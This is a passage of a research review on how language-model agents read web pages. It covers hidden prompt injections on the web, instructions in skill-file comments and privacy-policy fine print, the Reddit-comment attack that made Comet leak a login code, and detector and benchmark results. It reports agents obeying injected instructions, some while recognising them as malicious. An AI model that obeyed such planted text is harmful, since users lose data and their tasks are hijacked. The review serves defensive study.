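Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a plain text list instead of the screenshot. The penalty for sponsorship, the reward for endorsement and the effects of position all persisted. The tags evidently work through their wording, so they should still have an effect after any conversion that keeps the words. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a later poster by the same team, including Besbes and Kanoria, reports effects in the same directions for sponsorship and endorsement. It names newer models,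 including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but gives no figures.

### Emphasis and attention

For each token it processes, a language model assigns attention weights to the tokens before it, which determine how much each one contributes. Bold type and capitals draw a reader's eye, so it seems natural that directing a model's attention to the right words should improve its answers. PASTA, which increases the attention weights on chosen words while the model runs, supports this idea. Zhao and colleagues cite an average gain of 22% from PASTA for LLaMA-7B, an early open model.

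In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) took questions with known answers and changed the capitalization of the answer or the text around it, without changing the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, putting the answer in capitals against lower-case text raised attention on it by 2.1 percentage points and accuracy by 1.9. Alternating capitals, as in "wRoNg", raised attention by up to 2.8 points but lowered accuracy by up to 2.9. In Llama-3.1-8B, they lowered accuracy by up to 14 points. Text can evidently attract more attention because it looks strange, and that strangeness may make the words harder to interpret.

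A model can also become more accurate without giving more attention to the marked words. *It Is Not About What You Say* (2024) tested older models with different ways of marking part of a prompt. GPT-2 Large's accuracy rose from 22.1% to 29.7% when quotation marks replaced asterisks around the question, although its attention to the marked words stayed the same.

PASTA's gains are compatible with these results, since PASTA adjusts the attention weights directly and the other methods alter the input. Together, the findings rule out using attention to measure whether emphasis helped. The gains from capitals also need careful interpretation, because Dillitzer and colleagues always knew the answer and capitalised exactly those words. When they capitalised everything except the answer, accuracy tended to fall. This shows that models follow emphasis, but the writer of a web page can emphasise anything,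 including an advertiser's slogan. Capitals, unlike bold type, survive every conversion to text. Models that reason before answering were much steadier, and their accuracy on text typically changed by less than half a point.

### Disclaimers, corrections and retraction notices

Retraction notices and satire labels mark text that readers should not believe. No published experiment appears to have compared a model's answers when the same input does and does not include such a notice. In the closest studies, either the notice was absent or the documents were used for training.

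*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open-weight models on the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models wrongly answered that the article had not been retracted. They had only their training to rely on, so the result doesn't show whether models ignore a retraction notice when they are given one. A test of 34,070 sound articles produced only 28 false claims of retraction. An agent that opens the journal's own page might do much better, provided the converter doesn't treat the retraction notice as a banner and delete it.

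*Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on false documents, some of which opened with a disclaimer that they were false and a list of the false claims. When asked directly, the models easily recognised these documents as untrustworthy. Training on them could still increase the models' belief in the claims, although the disclaimers weakened the effect. Training changes a model permanently, so disclaimers may work better or worse on a page that an agent reads once.

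Zhang and colleagues' test gives the best indication that models would follow a correction. In another part of the test, where the input included a trusted record that settled the dispute between the observers, 11 of the 13 models gave the right answer at least 96% of the time. These included the models that had not used the observers' track records. The other two, the smallest Qwen models, often failed to give a usable answer. A correction that names the disputed fact and supplies the right value would probably work much the same way.

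Many notices are less helpful than that. "This is not medical advice" limits how far someone should rely on a page without contradicting anything on it, and a one-line satire label means that a whole article isn't meant as fact. The footnote on the filter page disputes the 99% figure but gives no other number, so a model that takes it seriously has to report doubt rather than choose between two answers. The experiments on conflicting sources mostly asked models to choose. They also didn't test the footnote mark, the sidebar or the box around a comment, and there is still no direct evidence of how much these cues change what a model believes.

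## Hidden text: instructions that readers cannot see and agents can

People can see the hiker's comment on the filter page and discount it. Other text on web pages never appears on screen, because the styling hides it or because browsers don't display that part of the page. Many converters pass hidden text on anyway, so an agent may read a sentence that no human visitor has seen. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched a large part of the public web for instructions aimed at AI systems and found that most were hidden. They then tested whether models obey these instructions.

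### A search of 1.2 billion URLs

The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They searched every page for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as variations on telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions, and found 27,860 matches. More than half were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles that quoted an injection to discuss it. Excluding these left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages at 285 hosts, or about eight affected pages per million.

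The paper's total is higher, at 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages, because it includes results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The team searched these for the same kinds of phrase, so the extra results can't be used to estimate how common injections are. They also change the mix of sites, supplying 1,757 of the 2,042 hosts in the full dataset. One message, identical except for one string, accounts for 1,018 hosts.

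About half of the injections, 7,887, were in HTTP headers, the lines of technical information that a server sends ahead of a page. Khodayari and colleagues counted every header match as genuine without checking its context, reasoning that such phrases have no ordinary use there. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) scanned 217 million responses from Common Crawl and found 7,959 sites sending headers aimed at AI agents, but counted only 30 injection attempts among them. The two results differ less than these counts suggest, because Khodayari and colleagues counted a header again on every page that came with it. Their header injections in Common Crawl came from at most 179 hosts, in a sample more than five times as large as Andrews's.

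### What a keyword search misses

If the confirmed matches are genuine, they give a minimum count of the injections in the archive. The full count is unknown because the researchers did not examine pages without a match. Their search could miss injections in other languages, in unusual wording or in encoded form, and it could not read text inside images. Common Crawl also leaves out most pages behind a login, and a site can hide an injection from visitors it does not identify as AI agents.

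The count is therefore a lower bound, but the paper's percentages are not. It reports that 99% of the injections try to replace the model's task and that 54 templates account for 95% of them. But the survey searched for phrases that tell a model to drop its task, so it would mostly find injections that do that. It would miss a hidden claim, such as a line stating that the rival filter had passed every laboratory test, which might mislead an agent just as badly.

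Google ran a similar search on several editions of Common Crawl and published its findings in April 2026. It also searched for typical phrases first, then had its Gemini model judge whether each passage looked out of place, and finally had people review the results. Most of the initial matches were again educational. Google found pranks, attempts to promote a business, attempts to keep AI systems away, and a few attempts to steal data or delete files. It judged most of them unsophisticated. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

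### How much of it is hidden

Of the 15,387 injections, 10,779 (70%) were in places that browsers never display. These included headers, data that sites publish for search engines, code comments and page metadata. The other 4,608 were in ordinary page elements, whose visibility depends on styling.

To check those, Khodayari and colleagues opened the pages in a browser in January 2026. Of the injections they could still check, 2,703 (92%) were hidden by styling and 236 were in view. Another 1,583 had disappeared since the crawl, and 86 were on pages that would not load. The styling used colour, size, position or overlapping elements, often in combination.

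The definition of "hidden" was broad, however. It included any text whose contrast with its background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that web accessibility guidelines recommend for normal text. Many people can read text somewhat paler than this. The grey disclosure at the bottom of the filter page might well count as hidden.

This may partly explain why a security company got such a different result. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the research team at Palo Alto Networks, classified 37.8% of the injections in the company's monitoring data as visible plain text. Its examples include lines in page footers, which it describes as usually overlooked by visitors. A pale footer line could count as visible in one study and hidden in the other. The samples also differ, since half of the injections in the academic dataset are in HTTP headers, which aren't among Unit 42's named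 categories.

### Who writes the instructions, and why

Site operators wrote 78% of the injections. Khodayari and colleagues grouped the messages by apparent purpose, and a message could have more than one, so the counts below add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal information | 4,093 | 1,795 |
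| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

Because the categories overlap, the share meant to protect content or detect bots is between 27% and 47%. To detect bots, an employer might hide an instruction for AI systems to include a telltale phrase in any job application they write. Disruption can also be defensive, since a site owner who doesn't want pages collected as training data may try to make the collector's model produce nonsense. The most common template in the dataset is a request for random numbers.

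Text that a site owner adds for protection still has no authority to instruct an agent. Someone who asks for a summary and gets random numbers has been let down, whatever the site owner intended. Unit 42's article opens with a visible note that AI agents should treat its examples as educational and not follow them. Under a rule like OpenAI's, that note has no more authority than the attacks in those examples, though a sensible agent would consider it.

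Comments left by strangers, the usual worry in discussions of this problem, made up only 1.8% of the injections in Common Crawl (220), but they appeared on 81 of the 285 hosts (28%). Their share of injections is smaller because a site operator can put an injection on thousands of pages by adding one line to a template, whereas a commenter usually affects only one page.

Injections also tend to last. The team retrieved copies of the affected Common Crawl pages from a year earlier where the Internet Archive had them, and 66% of those copies already contained an injection. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than on less popular ones, although some popular job and shopping sites had higher rates.

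A few site owners have more serious aims. Unit 42 found a page advertising a scam product that contained 24 attempts to make an automated advertising reviewer approve it, but knew of no confirmed case of this working on a deployed reviewer. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found sites hiding text to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Finding such instructions on a page shows what their writers wanted, but not whether any agent obeyed them.

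### Four views of the same injections

To measure obedience, Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different injections at random, each on a real page, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Every model received each page in four views:

- plain text, made by stripping the tags with Beautiful Soup;
- HTML, with its tags, scripts and comments;
- the raw response, which adds the HTTP headers;
- a Playwright snapshot of the rendered page.

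This gave 5,200 runs, or 1,300 per view. The researchers read every output to see whether the model had followed the injection and whether it had pointed the injection out.

The paper reports rates for each view and total counts for each group of models. The counts in the table can be calculated from these, but the failure counts for the snapshot and the raw response could each be off by one.

| Page view | Followed the injection | Failed runs | Share of all runs | Share of completed runs |
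|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 51 | 9 | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| Snapshot | 14 | 46 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| HTML | 14 | 264 | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Raw response | 2 | 335 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Three small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed injections most often. They followed 8% of those in plain text. The five medium-sized models and the two closed ones, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, together followed 17 injections, all of them in plain text by the same arithmetic.

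The closed models pointed out the injection in 25.1% of runs and the small models in 4.8%. In six runs, a model identified the instruction as malicious but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

### Whether flattening made the difference

Khodayari and colleagues conclude that models are more likely to obey hidden instructions when a page's HTML is flattened to plain text. They argue that HTML shows the model that a sentence is in a comment or a hidden block, and that without this markup the sentence looks like part of the article. The results are consistent with this explanation, but the four views also differ in other ways that could affect the results.

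Many runs on the longer views produced no usable answer, 20.3% of those on HTML and 25.8% of those on raw responses, because the page exceeded the model's input limit. A model that cannot finish reading a page also cannot obey it. Leaving out the failed runs raises the rate for HTML from 1.1% to about 1.4%. The rate for raw responses barely changes. (Dividing the published, rounded percentages would give 0.3% instead of 0.2%, but with only two successes the difference means little.)

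The completed runs are a different sample, however, with fewer long pages and fewer runs from models with short input limits. The fairest comparison would use only the page and model combinations that worked in every view. Even without that comparison, failed runs probably explain only part of the difference between HTML and plain text. For HTML to match plain text, models would have had to follow the injection in 37 of the 264 failed runs, or 14%, which is well above even the small models' 8% on plain text.

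The injection may also have been missing from some views. Khodayari and colleagues do not report checking that all 100 injections were present in all four views. An injection in an HTTP header appears only in the raw response. Stripping the tags also deletes comments and most metadata, as Saxton found with the imitation council page. If an injection was missing, the model had no instruction to follow, but the experiment would still have counted the run as resistance.

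For plain text, this strengthens the paper's case. Any injection that survived in the plain text should also have been in the HTML, yet models followed it more often in the plain text. The 3.9% may greatly understate how often models follow an injection that reaches them in plain text. If the sample had the same mix as the whole dataset, only about 30 of the 100 injections would have survived, and the models would have followed them in 51 of 390 cases, or 13%. The actual figure is probably lower, because the researchers sampled distinct messages and many of the header injections repeat the same few messages.

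A snapshot leaves out headers, comments and blocks that the styling removes from display, so injections placed there never reach the model. The snapshot's low rate could mean that its structure helped the model recognize the injections or that the injections were missing, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

Length is harder to rule out, because a hidden sentence makes up a much smaller part of a page's HTML than of its plain text, and the model may overlook it for that reason alone. The HTML also doesn't always show that text is hidden, since the style rules may be in a separate file.

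Khodayari and colleagues' data show that developers who switch from HTML to plain text should expect more obedience to injected instructions on pages like these. The data don't establish how much of the increase comes from lost cues, because the input's length changed along with the markup. The 81 successes come from only 100 injections, so a few unusually effective messages could have influenced the comparison.

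### Obedience with the markup intact

An earlier and smaller study, *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (Verma and Yadav, 2025), found that models often followed hidden instructions even when they were given the full HTML. Verma and Yadav built pairs of web pages that were identical except for a hidden instruction in one of them. They gave Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 9B the HTML and the visible text, asked for a one-paragraph summary, and judged by hand whether the instruction had influenced it. The instruction influenced the summary for 41 of 140 pages with Llama (29.3%) and 22 with Gemma (15.7%).

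Verma and Yadav do not report results separately for HTML and visible text. However, 44 of the 63 successes came from instructions in metadata, code comments or scripts, which do not appear in visible text, so the models must have read them in the HTML, with the surrounding tags in place. Markup alone is evidently not enough to make a model ignore hidden text.

Some markup may even increase hidden text's influence. Injections against Llama succeeded most often, 17 times, in the metadata field where sites normally describe their own page. A model that has to summarise a page has good reason to consult that field. The field may have made the injection more persuasive by labelling it as a description of the page, as the field is designed to do.

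The pages also made the hidden instructions easy to follow. One consisted of customer reviews full of meaningless business jargon, so the hidden instruction may have been the clearest sentence on the page. The instruction was to write a summary in the voice of a pirate, which Llama could do while still completing the user's task. Many injections on real pages require the model to abandon its task. These differences, along with the age of the models, make it impossible to attribute the gap between 29.3% and 1.1% to any single cause.

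### Twelve assistants and one hidden paragraph

Finished products add their own converters and safeguards. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* tested 12 consumer chat assistants in June 2026 with a review of wireless earbuds that don't exist. A paragraph outside the visible area contained instructions for AI assistants to call the earbuds the best available and add a code to their answer. Each assistant received its own copy of the page at a secret address, with its own code. The testers used the server's log to see which assistants had fetched the page and the codes to see which had obeyed.

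Nine assistants fetched the page. One of them, Mistral, repeated the praise and the code without mentioning that the praise contradicted the battery complaints it had just summarised. Claude, Grok and Kimi identified the hidden paragraph as attempted manipulation and warned the user about the page.

The log records that the server sent the page, but not what the assistant's converter passed to the model. Only four assistants certainly read the paragraph, because they obeyed or mentioned it. The other five may have ignored it, or their converters may have deleted it. Nearly all the assistants had only one run, and one success in nine attempts is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from below 1% to almost 50%.

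The page also contained a visible but unsupported claim, from an anonymous source, that the battery stopped holding a charge after about three months. Of the eight assistants that answered from the page, Gemini, Mistral, Qwen and ERNIE repeated the claim as fact, and the other four repeated it with a warning that it was unverified. The claim therefore misled more assistants than the obvious hidden command did. Three of the four assistants that repeated it as fact had not followed the hidden command, which suggests that a safeguard against injected instructions may do little to stop an assistant from believing a bad source.

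### A log of agents that followed an address

A server log can also record whether a visitor acts on an instruction. In *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026), pages on Martin Monperrus's website contained instructions in text too small and pale for people to notice. The instructions were for AI agents to request a certain address and include an identifier for the message and their own name. A link-following program could copy the identifier from the text, but an agent had to supply its own name.

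Over 11 days in April 2026, the log recorded 48 outside requests. Eleven contained the identifier, but none of those included a real name. According to the page, GPTBot, OpenAI's web crawler, carried out all three versions of the message. Yet GPTBot left the name blank or sent back the placeholder from the instructions. A simple program that collects web addresses from text would do the same, without a language model to interpret the message. The page attributes similar requests from ByteDance's crawler to this kind of address collection.

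One request, sent under the name of Baidu's crawler, gave "claude" as the agent's name but left out the identifier. This is the strongest evidence in the log that a model read the instruction, though it is ambiguous. The results also don't show how many agents read the hidden text and did nothing, so they can't be used to calculate an attack success rate. The experiment ended early when someone reported the hidden text to the hosting company as a policy violation.

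### Hidden comments in skill files

A skill is a set of written instructions, usually in Markdown, that tells an agent how to do a particular job. Someone who installs a skill wants the agent to follow it, so the file has an authority that a web page lacks. The agent may give text hidden in the file the same authority. A person who checks the skill in a formatted preview doesn't see its HTML comments, but the agent usually receives the raw file, comments included.

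In *When Skills Lie*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this with DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air. The user asked for help formatting code, and a comment at the end of an otherwise normal skill contained instructions to look for passwords and other secrets and send data to an outside server. Both models named at least one of the tools needed for this in their output, but neither did with the clean version of the skill. The researchers counted naming such a tool as a successful attack, and no tool actually ran.

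A short added instruction to treat skills as untrusted, not read or send sensitive data without the user's permission, and report hidden instructions stopped the attack on both models. The paper gives only a yes-or-no result for each model in each condition, on one request, so it shows that the attack and the defence can work but not how reliably. Treating all skills as untrusted can also make them less useful, since a skill only helps if the agent follows its ordinary instructions.

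Most malicious skills don't depend on hidden text. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined 98,380 published skills and confirmed 157 as malicious after running suspicious ones in isolated environments. Of the 632 problems it labelled in them, only 16 were instructions hidden in comments or invisible characters. The skills' main instruction files contained 84% of the problems, most of them readable by anyone who opened the file. The attackers seem to have relied on people not reading it. The paper gives 157 as a minimum because many of the other suspicious skills contained triggers that did not activate during the 60-second test.

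Invisible characters are harder for a reviewer to catch than comments, because they don't show up even in the raw file. *Scary Agent Skills* (2026), from the security blog Embrace The Red, used them to hide instructions in a skill, and Claude Code followed them with automatic approval of commands switched on. In a repeat of the demonstration on February 10, 2026, Claude Code consistently detected the characters and refused. A check of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, at about the same time found no such protection for skills.

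## Fine print, footers and comments in plain view

A writer can leave a sentence visible on the page and still expect most people to overlook it. Few visitors read a privacy policy to the end, and few follow instructions in a stranger's comment, but an agent may read both along with everything else. Checks for invisible text don't catch sentences placed there.

### Instructions in a privacy policy

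In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how agents and people handle this kind of text. They took 39 tasks on 19 real websites, such as looking up an airline booking, and altered the page for each task in six ways, making 234 pages. In the version they call fine-print injection, submitting a form brought up a long privacy policy. One clause told the reader to visit another website and enter personal information that the task didn't require, citing reasons such as identity verification.

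The agents received an invented person's details, including income, credit score and health insurance number, and an instruction to be careful with privacy. Thirty-nine people played the same invented person, and each did six tasks, one with each kind of alteration, so every percentage in the table is based on 39 attempts. The middle column is for a different alteration, a link on the form itself that encouraged users to enter private data on another site.

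| | Fooled by the policy | Fooled by the link on the form | Finished the task with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 18% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 38% | 97% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74% | 38% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 3% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 28% | 74% |
| People | 90% | 38% | 100% |

Of the 39 people, 38 (97.4%) accepted the altered policy. That figure isn't comparable with the agents' results, because an agent counted as fooled only if it carried out the clause. The 90% in the table uses a stricter measure, which also required people to enter inappropriate information, and is still higher than any agent's rate. The participants may have been less careful than usual because the data belonged to nobody. Even so, a user watching an agent work seems unlikely to catch a clause like this one.

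Operator resisted best, but Chen and colleagues attribute this to caution. It stopped or asked the user whenever it encountered sensitive information, even when the task required that information, and so finished only about half of the tasks.

All six systems date from May 2024 to March 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer ones. The closest recent evidence is from *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which placed the same instruction in the web pages, files and messages that eight agents read while working. It counted only cases in which the agent had read the instruction. In email, banking and travel tasks, GPT-4o obeyed 43.6% of the time, while GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. In two other sets of tasks, on coding and office work, those three obeyed at most 2.6% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 19.3% of the time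 in the first set and about two-thirds of the time in the other two.

The rates for the 2025 agents are therefore probably too high for some newer models but not all. The low rates also depend on the attack. The template printed in the paper addresses GPT-4 by name, which may have made it less effective against other companies' models. Three standard templates never worked on GPT-5.4 in 30 test cases, but text from an attack model trained against GPT-4o worked in a third of those cases.

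### Whether agents give small print equal weight

Chen and colleagues explain their result by arguing that people look at buttons and checkboxes and skim long documents, whereas agents give all visible text the same weight. If so, moving the clause to a more prominent place without changing its words should make no difference to an agent. None of the six versions tests this, because the clause always appeared in a pop-up policy and the other five alterations used different wording.

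Both texts were visible, yet every agent fell for the policy more often than for the link on the form. Equal weighting alone would not produce that difference. Chen and colleagues' other explanation, that the policy made the request sound plausible, fits better. It concerns wording and document type, and doesn't require agents to ignore layout. An agent that trusted official-looking policies more than ordinary page text would have produced the same results.

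The pop-up may also have contributed. A pop-up covers the page and requires a response, so this policy was much more prominent than one behind a footer link, which an agent might never have opened. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025) showed in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* that pop-ups can mislead agents without any fine print. A newer benchmark, *ANGLER* (2026), tests ordinary page text, pop-ups and sponsored content separately, but its pop-ups commonly contain the claim that the page is out of date, so the wording changes along with the format.

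The results also don't show that conversion caused the failures. Chen and colleagues describe all their agents as working from screenshots, which preserve size and position. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 accept only text, so they must have received the page in some other form, yet they fell for the policy about as often as GPT-4o and Claude did. The study shows that these agents were vulnerable to instructions in a policy, but not that layout was the cause.

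Inattention also only partly explains people's behaviour. It explains why someone would accept a policy unread, but it explains less well why most participants then entered the information requested in it.

Another of the six alterations was a switch that signed the user up for a paid membership unless it was turned off. The agents left it on in 74% to 100% of cases. Chen and colleagues conclude that people are warier of such defaults, but their table shows people leaving the switch on in 77% of cases, while their discussion gives 36%. At 77%, people would have done slightly worse than Operator and only moderately better than most of the other agents.

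As a remedy, Chen and colleagues suggest that agents take visual prominence into account when reading a page. That might protect an agent from a clause deep in a policy, but it would also lead the agent to give less weight to the footnote on the filter page.

### A Reddit comment that redirected Comet

Only someone who controls a site can write its privacy policy, but almost anyone can post a comment. *Mind the Web* (2025) describes text in comments, reviews and posts as the most direct way to manipulate a web agent. In July 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that a Reddit comment could redirect Perplexity's browser Comet.

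In Chaikin and Sahib's demonstration, described in *Agentic Browser Security*, a user opened a Reddit post and clicked a button to have Comet summarise the page. One comment contained instructions for the assistant, and Comet followed them. It looked up the email address on the user's Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code and read the code in the user's Gmail, where the user was already logged in. It then posted the address and the code as a reply to the comment, where the attacker could use them to take over the Perplexity account. The user did nothing after clicking the button. Brave's report mentions no actual victims.

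The instructions were behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader chooses to reveal it. A person looking at the page would have seen a stranger's comment with some words covered, and would have had little reason to think it concerned the summary.

Chaikin and Sahib blame Comet for passing part of the page to its model without distinguishing the page's text from the user's request. Separating the two better could have prevented the attack without any information about layout. Chaikin and Sahib did not test whether marking the commenter's name and the spoiler tag would have helped.

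Perplexity released a fix two days after Brave reported the problem, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. In mid-August the attack appeared to have stopped working, but after publishing its account on August 20, Brave discovered that Perplexity still hadn't fully fixed the problem. According to *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a page on Sahib's website, Brave then made several new disclosures, and OpenAI adopted some of Brave's recommendations in the Atlas browser.

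Phone apps present the same risk. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested five mobile agents on 1,111 samples with attacks placed in user-generated content. Success rates varied little by model, from 23.0% to 30.2%. The purpose of the injected text mattered most, followed by the app in which it appeared, then the model. Text that looked like a normal step in a procedure, such as a request to wait, worked up to 88% of the time. However, apps differ in task and surrounding text as well as layout, so differences between them can't be attributed to layout alone.

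### Which injections detectors miss

Some products scan a page for injections before the agent reads it. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) tested whether the success of these scans depends on where the injection is. They built realistic web pages, based on content that a commercial browser agent had retrieved, and put an injection in about half of them. More than 20 models then received the full HTML of 3,680 test pages and had to decide whether each page contained an injection.

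The results are given as balanced accuracy, which averages the share of injections that a model caught with the share of clean pages that it correctly passed:

balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2

Random guessing would score 50%. The table shows the average across models. Its paragraph row combines two of the paper's categories.

| Place of the injection | Visible to people? | Pages | Balanced accuracy |
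|---|---|---|---|
| Footer | Yes | 15 | 69.1% |
| Table cell | Yes | 2 | 71.1% |
| Paragraph | Yes | 1,028 | 75.2% |
| List item | Yes | 9 | 81.3% |
| Descriptive attribute, such as alternative text | No | 105 | 86.8% |
| Text hidden by styling | No | 169 | 87.4% |
| HTML comment | No | 127 | 90.9% |
| Hidden form field | No | 104 | 91.6% |
| Data attribute | No | 276 | 91.6% |

The models caught injections in HTML comments much more often than those in visible text. If every row used the same clean pages, specificity was constant and the whole difference comes from recall. The 15.7-point gap between HTML comments and paragraphs would then mean that the models caught about 31 more of every 100 injections in comments than in paragraphs.

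The paper's main text lists footers and table cells as the hardest places, but those results come from 15 and 2 pages respectively and, according to an appendix, are probably not significant. The numbers are small partly because the program that built the pages put an injection in a paragraph when it couldn't fit it in the intended place, which happened on 876 pages. The figure for paragraphs is much more reliable than the one for footers.

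The hidden and visible injections differed in wording as well as placement. The program inserted the hidden ones directly, while a language model rewrote the visible ones to match the rest of the page. Style itself affected detection, with average accuracy of 84.6% for explicit commands and 75.3% for camouflaged ones, so the rewriting could account for much of the gap between comments and paragraphs.

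The table doesn't rank places on a page by how dangerous they are, because its scores measure only detection and no agent acted on the pages. A detector may miss a polite sentence in a footer because it hardly looks like a command, and an agent may ignore it for the same reason. Detectors usually catch an injection in an HTML comment, but many converters would have deleted the comment before an agent saw it.

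The detectors seemed to use a page's structure as evidence. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues added harmless elements that resemble hiding places, such as ordinary code comments and hidden form fields. Average accuracy was about 90% on pages with none of these elements and about 81% on pages with three, though only 44 pages had none. Their own trained detector also depended on placement. Its F1 score was 0.905 in the standard test and 0.935 on unfamiliar websites, but 0.863 on kinds of attack absent from its training data and 0.788 on placements absent from that data.

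### Moving an injection around a site

No published study appears to have tested the same sentence in the article, sidebar, footer and comments of one page. The closest experiment, from *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025), injected text at different places in a copy of LinkedIn to persuade an agent to click a button or link to another site. The user had asked the agent to find out where a job candidate could legally work. In some runs, the user also told the agent to check the "About" section of the candidate's profile. The table shows how often three open models clicked.

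| Place of the injection | User named only the goal | User pointed to "About" |
|---|---|---|
| Random post in the main feed | 4% | 1% |
| Candidate's post in the main feed | 9% | 7% |
| Recommendations | 29% | 20% |
| "About" section | 52% | 59% |

The injection's location clearly mattered, but perhaps not because of layout. The agent would expect to find the answer in the "About" section, and the injection replaced the original text there. An agent looking for work permits may have found only a button. The percentages also include runs in which the agent never reached the injected text. Pointing the agent to "About" made the injection succeed more often there and less often everywhere else, which suggests that agents are most vulnerable to text in the place they are searching.

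Korgul and colleagues also tested one cue in isolation. On a copy of Gmail, they compared 35 pairs of injections in which the persuasive text came with either a button or a link. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B each clicked 46% of the buttons and 6% of the links, while Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked 66% and 9%. These agents read the accessibility tree, where buttons and links differ mainly in their role. This is strong evidence that the type of element can change what an agent does, although a button attracts clicks whether or not the agent trusts the text beside it.

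Guo and colleagues avoided one weakness of the LinkedIn experiment by counting only injections that the agent had read. In their coding tasks, the same instruction appeared in a README file, a to-do file, program code or a data file. GPT-5.4 obeyed it 2.6 times as often on average in the first two as in the last two. They call this the "trust region effect". The seven injected tasks gave very different results, however:

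| Place of the injection | List all files | Add unsafe database code | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| README | 86% | 79% | 3.4% |
| To-do file | 61% | 59% | 0.8% |
| Program code | 19% | 11% | 2.8% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 2.4% |

The whole advantage of README and to-do files comes from two tasks that look like ordinary programming work. On the other five tasks, which included deleting a system file, GPT-5.4 rarely obeyed the instruction, wherever it appeared. The users' requests also told the agent to look through any documentation before starting, which gave README and to-do files some authority that a data file lacked.

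The results for GPT-4o are harder to defend, because it obeyed instructions in web pages and strangers' reviews 55% to 64% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% for emails. One web placement was an advertising block on a restaurant's site, but the paper combines its results with those for other web text and reviews, so we can't tell whether the agent trusted the advert less. The ranking of placements also varied between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more susceptible to text in shared documents and calendars.

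When an attack failed, the agent usually ignored it without comment, so a user would often get no warning that the page contained an injection. GPT-4o explicitly refused in 0.7% of failed attacks and GPT-5.4 in 33.2%.

### The beginning and end of a page

Flattening a page also puts its text in a sequence, so a footer that people barely notice often becomes the last thing in the model's input before it decides what to do. Guo and colleagues found that instructions to GPT-4o worked best at the end of a text, with a 51.2% success rate compared with 39.5% at the start. With GPT-5.4, the difference was 3.4 points in office tasks and only 0.4 in coding. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that text at the bottom of a scientific paper influenced Gemini 3 Flash's review much more than text at the top or in the middle, though the wording mattered even more.

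*Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) found the opposite for a plain command in a README file. Agents that reached the command obeyed it 8% of the time at the start of the file, 4% in the middle and 2% at the end. The paper suggests that by the end, the agent had read enough to treat the text as documentation. When the command imitated the markers that separate messages, obedience instead rose from 6% at the start to 20% at the end. Imitated markers may be more convincing at the end of the file because real ones would come next.

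These results show that putting a footer at the end of the input may affect how much influence it has, though they don't support a general rule that agents trust whatever they read last. Most converters would put the filter page's footer at the end, so the commission disclosure would be in a position that people tend to overlook and some models weigh heavily.

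## The same page as HTML, Markdown, accessibility tree or screenshot

Converting a page changes more than its reading order. To test whether the view itself affects an agent, researchers have to give the same model the same page, with the same injected text, in several views. Few benchmarks do this.

### What the benchmarks count

Some web-agent security benchmarks test whether a model can detect an injection in a page, while others test whether the injection changes what an agent does during a task on that page. Benchmarks of the second kind differ in how far an attack must get to count as a success.

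*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on working copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a platform for software projects. The attacker could post, comment and open issues like any other member, but could not change the layout or create pop-ups. Depending on the model, agents began the attacker's task in 16% to 86% of cases but finished it in only 0% to 17%. Evtimov and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' limited ability rather than caution. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer agents, which can finish much longer tasks, may also finish the attacker's task more often.

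Korgul and colleagues, who ran the LinkedIn experiment, count an attack as successful once the agent clicks the injected button or link, because the attacker controls everything the agent sees after that. By this measure, attacks on six models from 2025 succeeded 25% of the time on average, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. These figures would not be comparable with WASP's even if both studies had shown agents the page in the same format.

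### Why most benchmarks use one view

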